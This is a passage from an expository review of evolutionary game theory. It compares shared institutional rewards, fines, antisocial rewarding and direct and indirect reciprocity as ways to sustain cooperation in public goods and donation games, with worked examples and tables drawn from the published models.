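Defectors get nothing from a shared reward if the institution can identify them, but it cannot always do so. Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, mention hosts that reward parasites because they cannot distinguish them from cooperative partners.

Suppose a defector has probability ε of passing for a cooperator and getting an equal share. In the ten-player donation game, someone who defects while the others cooperate saves 9 and expects to receive ε times ρ/10. To sustain full cooperation, the pool must be at least 90/(1 − ε). If the institution mistakes one defector in ten for a cooperator, it needs a pool of 100 instead of 90. If it mistakes half of them, it needs 180. Occasional mistakes therefore require only a somewhat larger pool, but an institution that can't tell defectors from cooperators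 at all cannot encourage cooperation, however large the pool.

### Defectors who reward one another

Defectors might also set up a reward fund of their own, which researchers call antisocial rewarding. The dispute over its possible effects began with *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games* (dos Santos, 2015). In that paper's model, contributors can avert the tragedy of the commons with a fund shared only among themselves, provided they solve the second-order problem, for example by sanctioning those who don't pay into the fund. But if defectors can also share a fund among themselves, cooperation breaks down even with such sanctions.

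In the simplest case, each fund pays every member the same amount. Cooperators and defectors then receive equal rewards from their separate funds, so the reward doesn't change the difference between their payoffs, just as an equal fee wouldn't. Cooperators still bear the original cost of contributing to the public good, so defectors still earn more.

Szolnoki and Perc change this by giving no profit to the only member of a reward fund. In their model, groups of five players can contribute to a public good, and each contribution of 1 is multiplied by r₁. Cooperators and defectors can also pay 1 into a fund for their own type. The fund returns r₂ to each member if it has at least two members, and otherwise returns only the 1. Players never lose money by joining and often gain some, so those who join neither fund die out. This avoids second-order free riding and leaves cooperators who reward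 each other competing with defectors who do the same.

With r₁ = 3.8 and r₂ = 2, contributing to the public good lowers a player's payoff by 0.24. If the other four players include both cooperators and defectors, the two funds don't change this difference, because the player will have a fellow member in either fund. If all four are cooperators, a defector would be alone in its fund and miss out on the fund's profit of 1, so cooperating is better by 0.76. If all four are defectors, defecting is better by 1.24. The funds therefore favour whichever type is more common.

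In a well-mixed population, cooperators in this example win only if they start with more than about 71% of the population. Raising r₂ to 5 lowers this threshold to 56%, but no reward can lower it to 50%. Consistent with this, Szolnoki and Perc found that when cooperators and defectors started in equal numbers, defectors always won if r₁ was below the group size.

The result was different on a square grid. Each player took part in five overlapping groups, and strategies spread between neighbours by the Fermi rule. Without funds, cooperators survived if r₁ was above 3.74. The funds lowered this threshold even though they paid cooperators and defectors equally. At r₁ = 3.5, a large enough increase in r₂ changed the population from all defectors to all cooperators.

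Szolnoki and Perc explain this by what each type gains from clustering. Clustered cooperators receive rewards and benefit from one another's contributions. Clustered defectors also receive rewards but have nobody to exploit, and they lose the rewards if they spread out among cooperators. At r₁ = 3.8 and r₂ = 2, the border between the two types stayed intact as cooperators advanced until no defectors were left. When Szolnoki and Perc replaced links between neighbours with random ones, cooperators needed a higher r₁, but always a lower one than in a well-mixed population.

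In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, Dos Santos and Peña (2017) re-examined this result with essentially the same payoffs but a different model of evolution. Each player cooperates with some probability z, and everyone starts with the same z. Mutants with a slightly different z appear one at a time and either die out or take over. Payoffs only weakly affect who reproduces, and each player belongs to one group instead of five.

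These assumptions make it possible to summarise the population's structure in a single number, the scaled relatedness κ (the Greek letter kappa). It measures how closely neighbours are related, after an adjustment for the fact that relatives also compete with one another. It is zero in a very large well-mixed population and about 0.25 on a large grid with four neighbours per player under the reproduction rule that dos Santos and Peña simulate. Cooperation can invade a population of defectors only if κ exceeds

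(nr₂ − r₁)/[(n − 1)r₁].

This threshold rises with r₂. For groups of five with r₁ = 3.8, it is 0.08 without a reward (r₂ = 1) and 0.41 with r₂ = 2. On the grid, rare cooperation could therefore spread without the funds but not with them. The funds reward whatever is already common, which at this stage is defection, but a larger reward helps cooperation persist once it is established.

Szolnoki and Perc found that cooperators took over the grid with these same values of r₁ and r₂. Both results can be right because cooperation was not rare in those simulations, which began with either a quarter of the players as rewarding cooperators or a solid stripe of them. In dos Santos and Peña's model, the same payoffs favour more cooperation once players cooperate with a probability above about 12%. Szolnoki and Perc report that their outcomes did not depend on the starting state, but the starting states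 they describe do not show whether a few scattered cooperators could have spread.

Dos Santos and Peña also found that living on a grid can make things worse for cooperators. They calculated the probability of cooperating above which selection favours more cooperation, and confirmed the direction of change in simulations of 400 players:

| Public good multiplier r₁ | Reward r₂ | Well-mixed population | Grid |
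|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 53% | 25% |
| 1.1 | 8 | 61% | 63% |

In the second case, the public good is almost worthless and the reward is very large. Suppose three of a player's four neighbours cooperate and one defects. If the player also defects, the lone defector gains a fellow member and a profit of 7, while the four neighbours together lose only 0.88 from the public good. Defecting helps the neighbours overall, and since neighbours on a grid tend to be related, selection can favour it. This can happen only if r₂ − 1 exceeds (n − 1)r₁/n, so it is not a danger when rewards are modest compared with the public good.

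Both of these spatial models treat the defectors' fund as being as effective as the cooperators', an assumption that may be too generous to defectors. According to dos Santos (2015), cooperation can recover if cooperators are better than defectors at rewarding one another, or if the money for rewards has to come from the public good, which leaves groups of defectors with little to put into a fund.

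In all of these models, the fund grows with the number of members instead of staying fixed, so each member's reward does not shrink as others join. If defectors had a fixed pool of their own, the first defector would gain the most from it, just as the first cooperator gains the most from the cooperators' pool. In the ten-player donation game, a sponsor who offered defectors a pool of 10 would raise the pool needed for full cooperation from 90 to 190, because a lone defector would collect all 10 and each of the ten cooperators would need 10 more to keep cooperating. Defectors could not easily create such a pool themselves, since nobody else would pay into a lone defector's pool.

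## Does sharing a reward work better than punishing defectors?

An institution could spend its budget for promoting cooperation on fining defectors instead of rewarding cooperators. If it divides a fixed budget for fines equally among the defectors, a lone defector bears the whole fine, and each additional defector reduces the fine for the others. A shared fine is therefore strongest when defectors are rare, whereas a shared reward is strongest when cooperators are rare.

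("Fine" here means any loss that the institution imposes. In the models below, imposing it costs the institution money, and nobody receives what the defector loses.)

### Equal budgets

Sasaki compares the two incentives in a public goods game where each multiplied contribution goes only to the other members of the group, so a contributor loses the full c, as in the donation game. The institution has a budget of g per member, or ng for a group of n, which it either divides among the cooperators or uses to fine the defectors.

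A cooperator's average share of the reward follows from the earlier formula for the pool, with ρ = ng. The average fine follows in the same way. The institution spends ng in every group that has at least one defector, which happens with probability 1 − x^n, and the average group has n(1 − x) defectors. Dividing one by the other gives g(1 − x^n)/(1 − x). The amount by which cooperators out-earn defectors is then

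with a reward: −c + g[1 − (1 − x)^n]/x

with fines: −c + g(1 − x^n)/(1 − x).

Replacing x by 1 − x turns one formula into the other. With groups of five, c = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the advantage of cooperating is:

| Cooperators in the population | With a reward | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 25% | 0.53 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 75% | −0.33 | 0.53 |
| almost all | −0.50 | 1.50 |

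With the reward, cooperators do better than defectors when they are rare and worse when they are common, so any mixed population settles at 48% cooperators. With fines, cooperators do better only when they are common, so a population that starts with more than 52% cooperators reaches full cooperation, and one that starts with fewer ends up with none.

Both incentives start to matter at g = c/n, when the budget for the whole group equals c. That is just enough to compensate one cooperator or to deter one defector. Both are enough for full cooperation from any mixed start at g = c, when the institution could pay c to every member of the group or take c from every member. For budgets in between, the results in groups of five are:

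| Per-head budget g | Cooperators with a reward | Cooperators needed at the start with fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% |

The better use of a small budget depends on how much of the population cooperates at the start. If everyone does, fines with g = 0.25 maintain full cooperation, while cooperation would fall to 11% with a reward of the same size. If almost everyone defects at the start, the fines don't raise cooperation.

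The difference grows with the size of the group. In the ten-player donation game with c = 1, a reward pool just above 9 attracts the first cooperator, but sustaining full cooperation takes a pool of 90. With fines, a budget of 9 sustains full cooperation, because a lone defector would bear the whole fine, but attracting the first cooperator takes more than 90.

These patterns depend on the defection ratio ζ, which is 1 in Sasaki's game. When ζ is below 1/2, as described earlier, a shared reward can make both a mixture and full cooperation stable. Fines can also produce a stable mixture, but when ζ is above 2, because the formulas are symmetric and exchanging the roles of cooperators and defectors also exchanges T − R and P − S. For example, suppose ζ = 4, groups are very large, and the budget for fines is 20% larger than the amount that makes full defection unstable. A population of defectors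 would then move to 12% cooperators and stop there. It would reach full cooperation only if something else raised the share of cooperators above 54%.

### If players can stay out

The results so far assume that everyone must play. Sasaki also lets players decline the game and receive 0. Those who join pay an entrance fee, and a group needs at least two participants. In the main example, groups have up to five members, with c = 1, r = 3 and a fee of 0.5. If everyone joins and contributes, each player earns 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

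Without incentives, the population cycles. Defectors earn more than cooperators, so cooperation declines. Once few cooperators are left, defectors pay the fee and get almost nothing for it, so players leave. When almost everyone is out, a few cooperators who meet one another earn more than the outsiders, and players start to join again. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, so cooperation appears only in short bursts.

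Fines can stop this cycle at full cooperation. With g = 0.25, a lone defector in a full group of cooperators saves 1 but pays a fine of 1.25, so defectors can't spread again. If participation is compulsory, this budget works only when at least 89% cooperate at the start. If it is optional, full cooperation is the long-run outcome from any start, because people stop participating when everyone defects. Small random changes then eventually bring in enough cooperators at once for cooperation to take over. A budget just above c/n is enough for this, so the required budget per head falls as groups grow.

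The option to leave helps cooperation much less with rewards than with punishment. With g = 0.25 and compulsory participation, the population would settle at 11% cooperators. Everyone would then earn about −0.16, since the public good would not be worth the entrance fee. Players who are free to leave do so, which is better for them but ends cooperation. In this example, joining is worthwhile only if at least one sixth of the participants cooperate, which requires a g of about 0.28. With larger rewards, participants can settle at the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as under compulsory participation, so the option to leave does not increase cooperation.

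Sasaki's result requires an institution that can exclude anyone who does not pay the fee. Sasaki compares this to a wedding vow, which people can decline but which binds them once they make it. The result would not apply to a shared climate or fishery that outsiders can keep using. *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* (Bravo and Squazzoni, 2013) reports a different result from an experiment, in which punishment had the stronger effect by itself but rewards did when participation was voluntary.

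### First carrot, then stick

Rewards work best when cooperators are rare and fines work best when defectors are rare, so an institution could start with rewards and switch to fines as cooperation spreads. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen and colleagues show that this is the best way to divide a fixed budget in the ordinary public goods game, where defecting gains F = c(1 − r/n) instead of c.

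Suppose the institution spends a fraction w of its budget on rewards and the rest on fines. The advantage of cooperating is then

−F + w·g[1 − (1 − x)^n]/x + (1 − w)·g(1 − x^n)/(1 − x).

For any given x, this is linear in w, so it is highest at one end of w's range. The institution should therefore put all its money into whichever incentive is stronger at that x. As x rises, the reward term falls and the fine term grows, and they are equal at x = 1/2. The best policy is to spend everything on rewards while fewer than half the population cooperate, and everything on fines after that. The switching point doesn't depend on the budget, the multiplier or the group size.

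The switch point does move if one incentive is more effective than the other. Suppose each unit spent on fines costs defectors 1.5, while each unit spent on rewards gives cooperators only 1. In groups of five, the switch should come at about 38% cooperators.

Switching between reward and punishment almost halves the budget needed to reach full cooperation. With five players, c = 1 and r = 2, a player gains 0.6 by defecting, and either incentive alone needs a budget g of 0.6 to bring a population of defectors to full cooperation. The combined policy is weakest at the switching point, where each unit of g changes payoffs by 1.94, so it needs a g of about 0.31. With a smaller budget, the population can get stuck at a mixture of cooperators and defectors before the switching point, even though full cooperation would be stable once reached.

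The same holds in the ten-player donation game. A reward pool of 45 leads to about 50% cooperators, and full cooperation through rewards alone takes twice as much. But an institution with slightly more than 45 could use rewards to bring the share of cooperators just above one half, then spend the same sum on fines. As defectors switched to cooperating, the fine on each remaining defector would grow, until nobody defected. The institution could then cut its budget for fines to just above 9.

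As an everyday example, Chen and colleagues suggest that a teacher with an unruly class should first reward the few pupils who behave well, and start reprimanding the others once good behaviour is normal. They quote the sociologist Pamela Oliver on an arts fund that needs contributions from only 5% of the population. The fund can reward donors by printing their names in a programme, but punishing the other 95% would be silly.

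### The combined policy on a grid

Chen and colleagues also simulated a grid of 10,000 players. Each player takes part in five overlapping groups with its neighbours and copies them by the Fermi rule. In each group of five, the institution pays rewards if at most two members cooperate and imposes fines if at least three do. Each run started with a single cooperator.

With r = 2 and a g of 0.22, rewards alone spread small clusters of cooperators over the whole grid, but defectors survived between them. Fines with a g of 0.75 produced a solid block of cooperators that grew until it covered the grid. The combined policy led to full cooperation with a g of only 0.22. At first it produced scattered clusters, as rewards alone had. Once cooperators made up more than half of a neighbourhood, the institution switched to fines there, and solid blocks formed and spread.

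In a well-mixed population with a g of 0.22, cooperation would have stopped rising at about 31%, and the institution would never have switched to fines. On the grid, some neighbourhoods pass 50% cooperation long before the average does. This is probably why Chen and colleagues found that the policy worked better when the institution responded to local levels of cooperation than when it responded to the level in the whole population.

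Clustering is less helpful when fines are the only incentive. A lone cooperator could invade under a narrower range of conditions on the grid than in a well-mixed population, especially when the public good was very productive. The advantage of the combined policy held in runs with eight neighbours, smaller populations, a different imitation rule and mistakes by players or by the institution. This advantage also didn't depend on whether the players funded the budget through an equal fee.

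### What the institution spends

Once everyone cooperates, an institution that uses rewards must keep paying every player, while one that uses fines spends nothing until somebody defects. Chen and colleagues measured how much an institution spends to restore full cooperation after a single player defects. Rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as fines or a policy combining the two, and the difference grew in proportion to population size.

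Fines cost less than rewards when almost everyone cooperates. If 10,000 players form 2,000 groups of five and only one player defects, the institution imposes a fine in one group but pays a reward in all 2,000. When cooperation is first being established, most players are defectors, so the institution has to fine almost everyone. Fines then cost about as much as rewards or slightly more, and the combined policy costs less than either.

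Duong and colleagues find a similar gap for a fixed bonus instead of a shared pool. They calculate the total expected payments in a finite population of N players who follow the Fermi rule. If payoffs strongly influence copying and the bonus θ is large enough to sustain cooperation, the expected cost each time a defector appears is N²θ. Replacing the bonus with a fine of θ in their formula gives N²θ/(N − 1), because the institution then pays to fine one defector instead of rewarding N − 1 cooperators. In a population of 10,000, rewards would cost 9,999 times as much as fines, which is within the range Chen and colleagues report.

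An institution that pays slightly too small a bonus can spend more in total than one that pays enough. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and ten players, Duong and colleagues find that the total cost first rises with the bonus, then falls, and then rises again if payoffs strongly influence players' choices. They suggest that the cost falls because many players switch to cooperation.

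Duong and colleagues also study a mixed scheme in which the institution uses whichever incentive is cheaper at the moment. It pays θ to each cooperator when cooperators are in the minority and takes θ from each defector when defectors are in the minority. If the two incentives are equally efficient, this scheme also switches at 50%, but for a different reason. Its incentive per player is the same at every level of cooperation, so switching minimises the institution's total spending. Under a fixed budget, the institution spends the same total whenever anyone receives an incentive, and switching maximises the amount per recipient.

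### What the players earn

Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, judge the incentives by the population's average payoff instead of its level of cooperation. They argue that groups with higher payoffs are the ones that survive, and that players would prefer an institution that leaves them better off.

In their model, every player pays g to the institution before the game. The institution keeps the money even if there is nobody to reward or fine, as with a police force that has to be paid in quiet years too. In the main example, groups have four members, r = 2 and c = 1. Each contribution then costs 1 and produces 2, so the public good adds x to the average payoff when a share x of the population cooperates. The average payoff, after the fee, is

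with a reward: x − g(1 − x)^4

with fines: x − g − g(1 − x^4).

A reward returns the fee to the players, except in groups with no cooperators. With fines, players lose both the fee and any fines they pay, and get neither back. Even if everyone cooperates and nobody pays a fine, the average payoff is 1 − g, compared with 1 under a reward.

Fines can still be the better choice if players make no mistakes, because they can sustain full cooperation with a small budget. With g = 0.25, fines keep a fully cooperative population stable, with an average payoff of 0.75. A reward of the same size leads to only 46% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.43. With g = 0.4, however, the reward leads to 80% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.80, compared with 0.60 under fines.

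At these intermediate budgets, a mixture of rewards and fines can do better than either alone. Dong and colleagues put as much of the budget into rewards as they can without making full cooperation unstable, which is two thirds when g = 0.25. If everyone else cooperates, a player who defects saves 0.5 but loses a reward of 0.17 and pays a fine of 0.33, so they break even. When everyone cooperates, nobody is fined and two thirds of the fee comes back as rewards, so the average payoff is 0.92.

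Dong and colleagues then let players make mistakes, by having them choose at random with some small probability. With an error rate of 1%, rewards gave the highest average payoff for small and large budgets, and fines or a mixture did so in between. With an error rate of 10%, rewards were best at every budget. Solving their equation for the 10% case gives these results:

| Per-head budget g | Cooperators with a reward | Cooperators with fines | Average payoff with a reward | Average payoff with fines |
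|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 48% | 37% | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 93% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 87% | 97% | 0.87 | −0.14 |

At g = 0.5, the better incentive depends on whether the goal is cooperation or earnings. Fines produce much more cooperation, but players earn less than half as much as they would with a reward. At g = 0.25, fines more than double cooperation compared with no incentive but still leave players worse off.

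Mistakes weaken the case for fines in two ways. They prevent full cooperation, so with a small budget the population can no longer stay in the cooperative state that made fines attractive. They also ensure there are always defectors to fine. Even with 93% cooperators, about a quarter of groups of four have at least one defector, and the institution spends its whole budget in each of those groups.

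The policy of rewarding first and fining later has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues confirm that it still promotes cooperation best when players make mistakes. But once more than half the population cooperate, the policy uses only fines, even though rewards then give a higher average payoff.

How much worse fines do than rewards depends on what happens to the money. Suppose g = 0.5, the error rate is 10%, and the institution returns unused money to the whole population. The average payoff with fines would then rise from 0.30 to 0.67, close to the 0.71 that players would earn with a reward. If the institution could also collect the fines and return them equally to everyone, instead of the money being lost, the average payoff would be 0.80, higher than with a reward. The case for rewards is therefore strongest where punishment destroys something of value, or where the institution costs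 as much to run when idle as when in use.

### Welfare with a fixed bonus

Two papers that share some authors also count everyone's payoff, but they study a fixed bonus or a fixed fine instead of a shared pool. Nguyen and colleagues found in grid simulations that the cheapest effective bonus was often not the best for social welfare. The other paper, from 2026, derives similar results mathematically for well-mixed populations and also compares bonuses with fines.

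In the 2026 model, the institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives aθ, where a is the efficiency of the reward. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the bonus that maximizes welfare is either zero or, when payoffs strongly influence copying, close to the amount that just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. In a donation game with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, this amount is about 1.28. If a is above 1, players receive more than the institution spends, and larger bonuses can keep raising welfare, which conflicts with keeping the institution's costs down.

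A fine lowers welfare through both the institution's spending and the defector's loss, as in the model of Dong and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues compare a bonus and a fine that change a player's payoff by the same amount, whereas Sasaki compares equal total budgets. Under Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, with 100 players and equally efficient incentives, the bonus gives at least as much welfare as the fine at every size of incentive, provided that at least 9% of the money reaches the cooperators.

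Fines produced higher welfare than bonuses only when they were much more efficient and cooperation was extremely productive. With a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 25, a bonus that delivered 30% of the money did better than a fine with 45% efficiency, but a fine with 60% efficiency did better than the bonus at some intermediate sizes. At less extreme values of b/c, the best fine size was usually zero.

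This comparison leaves out an advantage of fines. Nguyen and colleagues, like Duong and colleagues, add up results only over periods when the population has both cooperators and defectors. If mutations are rare, a population with a sufficient incentive spends most of its time in full cooperation. During that time, fines cost nothing, but a bonus is paid to every cooperator in every round, and if only 30% of the money reaches them, the other 70% is wasted. If the totals included those periods, inefficient rewards might no longer be better for welfare than fines.

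### When a bonus is too small

In the 2026 study *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, a bonus for plain cooperators, who neither punish defectors nor reward others, did not increase cooperation on a grid. Fining defectors increased it more than any other use of fines. This seems at first to count against rewards.

The size of the bonus explains much of this. The payoffs on the grid were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The bonus was 1 per interaction, so defecting was still better against a cooperator, and the two choices were equal against a defector. The simulations therefore show that a bonus for plain cooperators is ineffective when it is too small to offset the gain from defecting against a cooperator. They do not test a bonus large enough to do so.

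The same study analyses a well-mixed population in which a bonus of 1 exactly cancels the gain from defecting on a plain cooperator or on another defector. Most starting states in this population moved toward plain cooperation, although plain cooperation was not stable.

The fine of 1 was no larger than the bonus, and the study calls it small compared with what defectors gain. It worked better on the grid partly because it helped all three kinds of cooperator against defectors. The bonus helped only the plain cooperators, and it helped them against punishers and rewarders as well as defectors. A bonus of 1 for all three kinds would create the same payoff differences as a fine of 1 on defectors, so both would affect behaviour in the same way. But the bonus would transfer money to the players without loss, while each fine would cost the institution 1 and the defector another 1.

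## How does a shared reward compare with reciprocity?

Rewards and fines both need an institution with a budget. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation without one, because players respond to what others have done. In direct reciprocity, they respond to how a partner has treated them, and in indirect reciprocity to how that partner has treated other people.

### Direct reciprocity

The best-known strategy for direct reciprocity is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. This requires a repeated game. If the same two players meet again with probability w after each round of the donation game, they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

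Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares tit-for-tat with unconditional defection. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. In a population of tit-for-tat players, defectors therefore do worse if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, that is, if w > c/b.

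With b = 3 and c = 1, playing tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player earns more than defecting only if the chance of another round exceeds one third. If that chance is 0.8, two tit-for-tat players each earn 10 over an average of five rounds, while a defector earns only 3 against a tit-for-tat player.

This calculation assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they keep retaliating in turn. More generous players, who sometimes cooperate after a defection, can end the retaliation. In a long game, they can forgive up to a fraction 1 − c/b of defections, or two thirds in the example, before unconditional defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation.

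### Indirect reciprocity

Strangers who meet only once can't use tit-for-tat, but they can use reputations. In Nowak's simplest model, cooperators help everyone except people they know to be defectors, and q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Cooperators always help each other, so each earns b − c. A defector gets help only from cooperators who don't know about the defector's past, and earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperation is stable if

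b − c > b(1 − q), that is, if q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, q must also exceed one third. The two conditions have the same form because w and q both measure how much help a defector loses, either because the partner stops helping after the first round (w) or because the partner has heard about the defector beforehand (q).

The model doesn't explain how players form reputations. If refusing to help a defector gave a player a bad reputation, players would have to help defectors to protect their own reputations. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) analyse social norms that specify both whom to help and how to judge those who help or refuse. Under eight well-known norms that support full cooperation, players with good reputations can refuse to help those with bad reputations and still keep their good reputations.

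Glynatsi and colleagues calculate that a good reputation is worth exactly one extra gift, b, if players help only people in good standing and a player's new reputation doesn't depend on the old one. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's reputation but the community misjudges an action with probability e. Helping someone in good standing then raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2e, so it is worthwhile if (1 − 2e)b > c. If c = 1, helping is worthwhile at error rates below a third when b = 3, but only below about 4.5% when b = 1.1.

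### How the first cooperators survive

Reciprocators can keep defectors out under the conditions given so far, but it is harder for them to spread among defectors. A lone tit-for-tat player loses c in the first round with every partner and gets nothing back, while the defectors earn 0.

Suppose that a share x of a large well-mixed population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat players earn x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c on average, and defectors earn xb. These are equal at

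x = c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

This is a tipping point. Tit-for-tat takes over from any higher share and disappears from any lower one. The formula for reputation is the same, with q in place of w. For b = 3 and c = 1, it gives:

| Chance of another round (w), or of knowing a reputation (q) | Reciprocators needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

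A shared reward has no such requirement. In one-shot donation games between pairs, a pool slightly above 1 is enough for cooperation to spread from a single cooperator. Cuesta and colleagues consider a single cooperator's ability to start this spread an important advantage of the reward.

Reciprocators can sometimes get past a low tipping point by chance. Nowak considers finite populations in which payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread. If the tipping point is below one third, a single tit-for-tat player's strategy takes over the population more often than a strategy with no effect on payoffs would. With b = 3 and c = 1, the tipping point is below one third when w is above 0.6.

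Mutation can also supply enough reciprocators. In Nowak's 2026 simulations of direct reciprocity, pairs played infinitely many rounds, which makes the tipping point very low, and players occasionally switched to random strategies. Strategies similar to tit-for-tat invaded defectors in small clusters. Even when the cost was 95% of the benefit, populations of 1,000 spent nearly all their time cooperating if payoffs strongly influenced copying and between 0.5% and 5% of players mutated at each step. Cooperation was less stable in populations of 100. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because reciprocators had gradually become too lenient, which let defectors return. In larger populations, frequent mutation maintained a variety of strategies that slowed this drift.

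One form of reciprocity can spread from a very small share of players, even in one-shot games. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence in N-player giving games*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2025) study players who help everyone in their group if someone helped them in the previous round. If nobody did, they help only people with a good reputation, which in this model means others who follow the same strategy. While these players are rare, they seldom receive help and so give almost nothing to defectors. Once they are common, they help defectors more often, which limits their spread.

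They can invade if b is more than twice c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they settle at 50% of the population when players meet in pairs, but at only 7% in groups of ten. The model assumes everyone knows who has a good reputation. At q = 1, the tipping point in the simpler reputation model is also zero, so perfect information accounts for much of the difference. If keeping track of help and reputations lowers a player's payoff by 0.05 per round, a tipping point appears at about 6% for pairs, and the stable share falls to 44%.

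### What each mechanism requires

For the donation game in a well-mixed population with an externally funded pool, the main differences are:

| | Shared reward | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The institution must identify cooperators | Players must recognise a partner and remember the last round | Players must know how a partner treated others |
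| Can a lone cooperator invade defectors? | Yes, if the pool exceeds the cost of cooperating | No | No, in the simplest model |
| Does b affect whether cooperation is stable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who bears the cost of sustaining cooperation? | The donor | Reciprocators who meet a defector for the first time | Cooperators who help a defector by mistake |

The benefit b matters a lot for reciprocity because the penalty for defecting is the loss of future help. If b falls from 3 to 1.1, the chance of another round must exceed 91% instead of 33%, which means an average of more than 11 rounds. The pool needed in a one-shot game stays the same.

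Once established, reciprocity is much cheaper than a shared reward, because when everyone reciprocates, players pay only the ordinary cost of cooperating. In one-shot games between pairs, an institution would need to provide a pool of 2 for every pair in every round to sustain full cooperation, even if it raised the money through an equal fee.

### Rewards for tit-for-tat players

An institution can also use rewards to lower the tipping point. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma*, models this for tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors in a repeated game. In the notation used here, the tipping point without incentives is

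x = (P − S)/[(R − P)/(1 − w) + 2P − T − S].

The numerator is what a tit-for-tat player loses in the first round against a defector. The denominator grows with the number of rounds because two tit-for-tat players gain more from each other the longer they play.

Kangas distinguishes targeted incentives, which change one of the game's payoffs, from general ones, which apply to a type of player. Suppose the institution raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from R to R(1 + η), removes a fraction f of the temptation T, and gives every tit-for-tat player a general reward φ for each partner. Combining Kangas's equations gives

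x = (P − S − φ)/[(R(1 + η) − P)/(1 − w) + 2P − T(1 − f) − S].

A general fine on defectors has the same effect as a general reward of the same size. For Kangas's example, with T = 8, R = 6, P = 4, S = 2 and a 75% chance of another round, the formula gives:

| Incentive | Tit-for-tat players needed at the start |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Fine that removes half of T | 20% |
| Fine that removes all of T | 14% |
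| Mutual cooperation pays 50% more | 11% |
| General reward of 1 per partner | 17% |
| General reward of 2 per partner | none |

A bonus for mutual cooperation never removes the tipping point, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors never receives it. Fines on T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, have the same limitation, since defectors who meet only other defectors never earn T. A general reward works from the start because it covers the tit-for-tat player's first-round loss.

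The model is bistable, so targeted incentives can lead to full cooperation, but only if enough players start with tit-for-tat. A tipping point of 20% is the starting share needed. Kangas misinterprets it as meaning that about 80% of players cooperate, and wrongly concludes that targeted incentives can never eliminate defection.

Kangas's general reward is a fixed bonus, not a shared pool. A shared pool slightly above 2 per pair would also remove the tipping point, and would give out half as much as the bonus once everyone played tit-for-tat.

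### When players pay for rewards themselves

A reputation can also be a reason for individuals to give up some of their own payoff to reward others. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, Saptarshi Pal and Christian Hilbe study a donor who can give up c so that a recipient gains b. The recipient can then give up γ to reward the donor. When strangers meet only once, the recipient gains nothing by rewarding the donor, so the donor can't expect a reward and doesn't cooperate.

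This changes if the donor knows the recipient's habits with probability λ (lambda). Suppose that donors cooperate unless they know that a recipient doesn't reward cooperation. A recipient who always rewards it earns b − γ. A recipient who never does so saves γ but receives b only from donors who don't know this, and earns b(1 − λ). Rewarding is therefore worthwhile if

λ > γ/b.

The reward must also be worth more than c to the donor, and the recipient must give up less than b to provide it. If b = 4 and γ = 1, for example, donors must know a recipient's habits more than a quarter of the time. In simulations with 100 players, nearly everyone learned to cooperate and to reward cooperation once λ exceeded γ/b.

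The condition resembles q > c/b from indirect reciprocity, except that here people have a reputation for rewarding those who help rather than for helping.

Defection without rewards is still an equilibrium, but the population can drift away from it. If nobody rewards cooperation, donors who would cooperate with a known rewarder earn the same as unconditional defectors, so they can become more common by chance. A recipient who rewards cooperation can then get their help.

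When recipients reward donors, they fund the rewards because they expect help in return, so the benefit b matters. Each donor gets a separate reward that doesn't shrink as other people cooperate, unlike a share of a central pool. A central institution doesn't need to attract help for itself, but it does need funding. If it announces its rules and everyone believes them, players know in advance that it will reward cooperation, whereas recipients have to show through their reputations that they will do so.

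In larger groups, players may leave the rewarding to others. Suppose four people play a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, so contributing 1 costs a player 0.5 on balance. Afterwards, each can pay 0.1 per person to reward others who contributed. If each reward is worth 0.2, a player needs rewards from all three others to make contributing worthwhile, so anyone known not to reward would lose the others' contributions. If each reward is worth 0.4, two rewards are enough, so one of the four can stop rewarding without discouraging the rest from contributing.

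More valuable rewards can make second-order free riding easier. When mutations were rare in the simulations, full cooperation evolved only for a narrow range of reward sizes. When mutations were more frequent, rewarders and free riders coexisted. Free riders kept the payoff that rewarders gave up to reward others, while rewarders were more often in groups where people contributed.

According to *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, the combination of such individual rewards with a central institution is largely unexplored.

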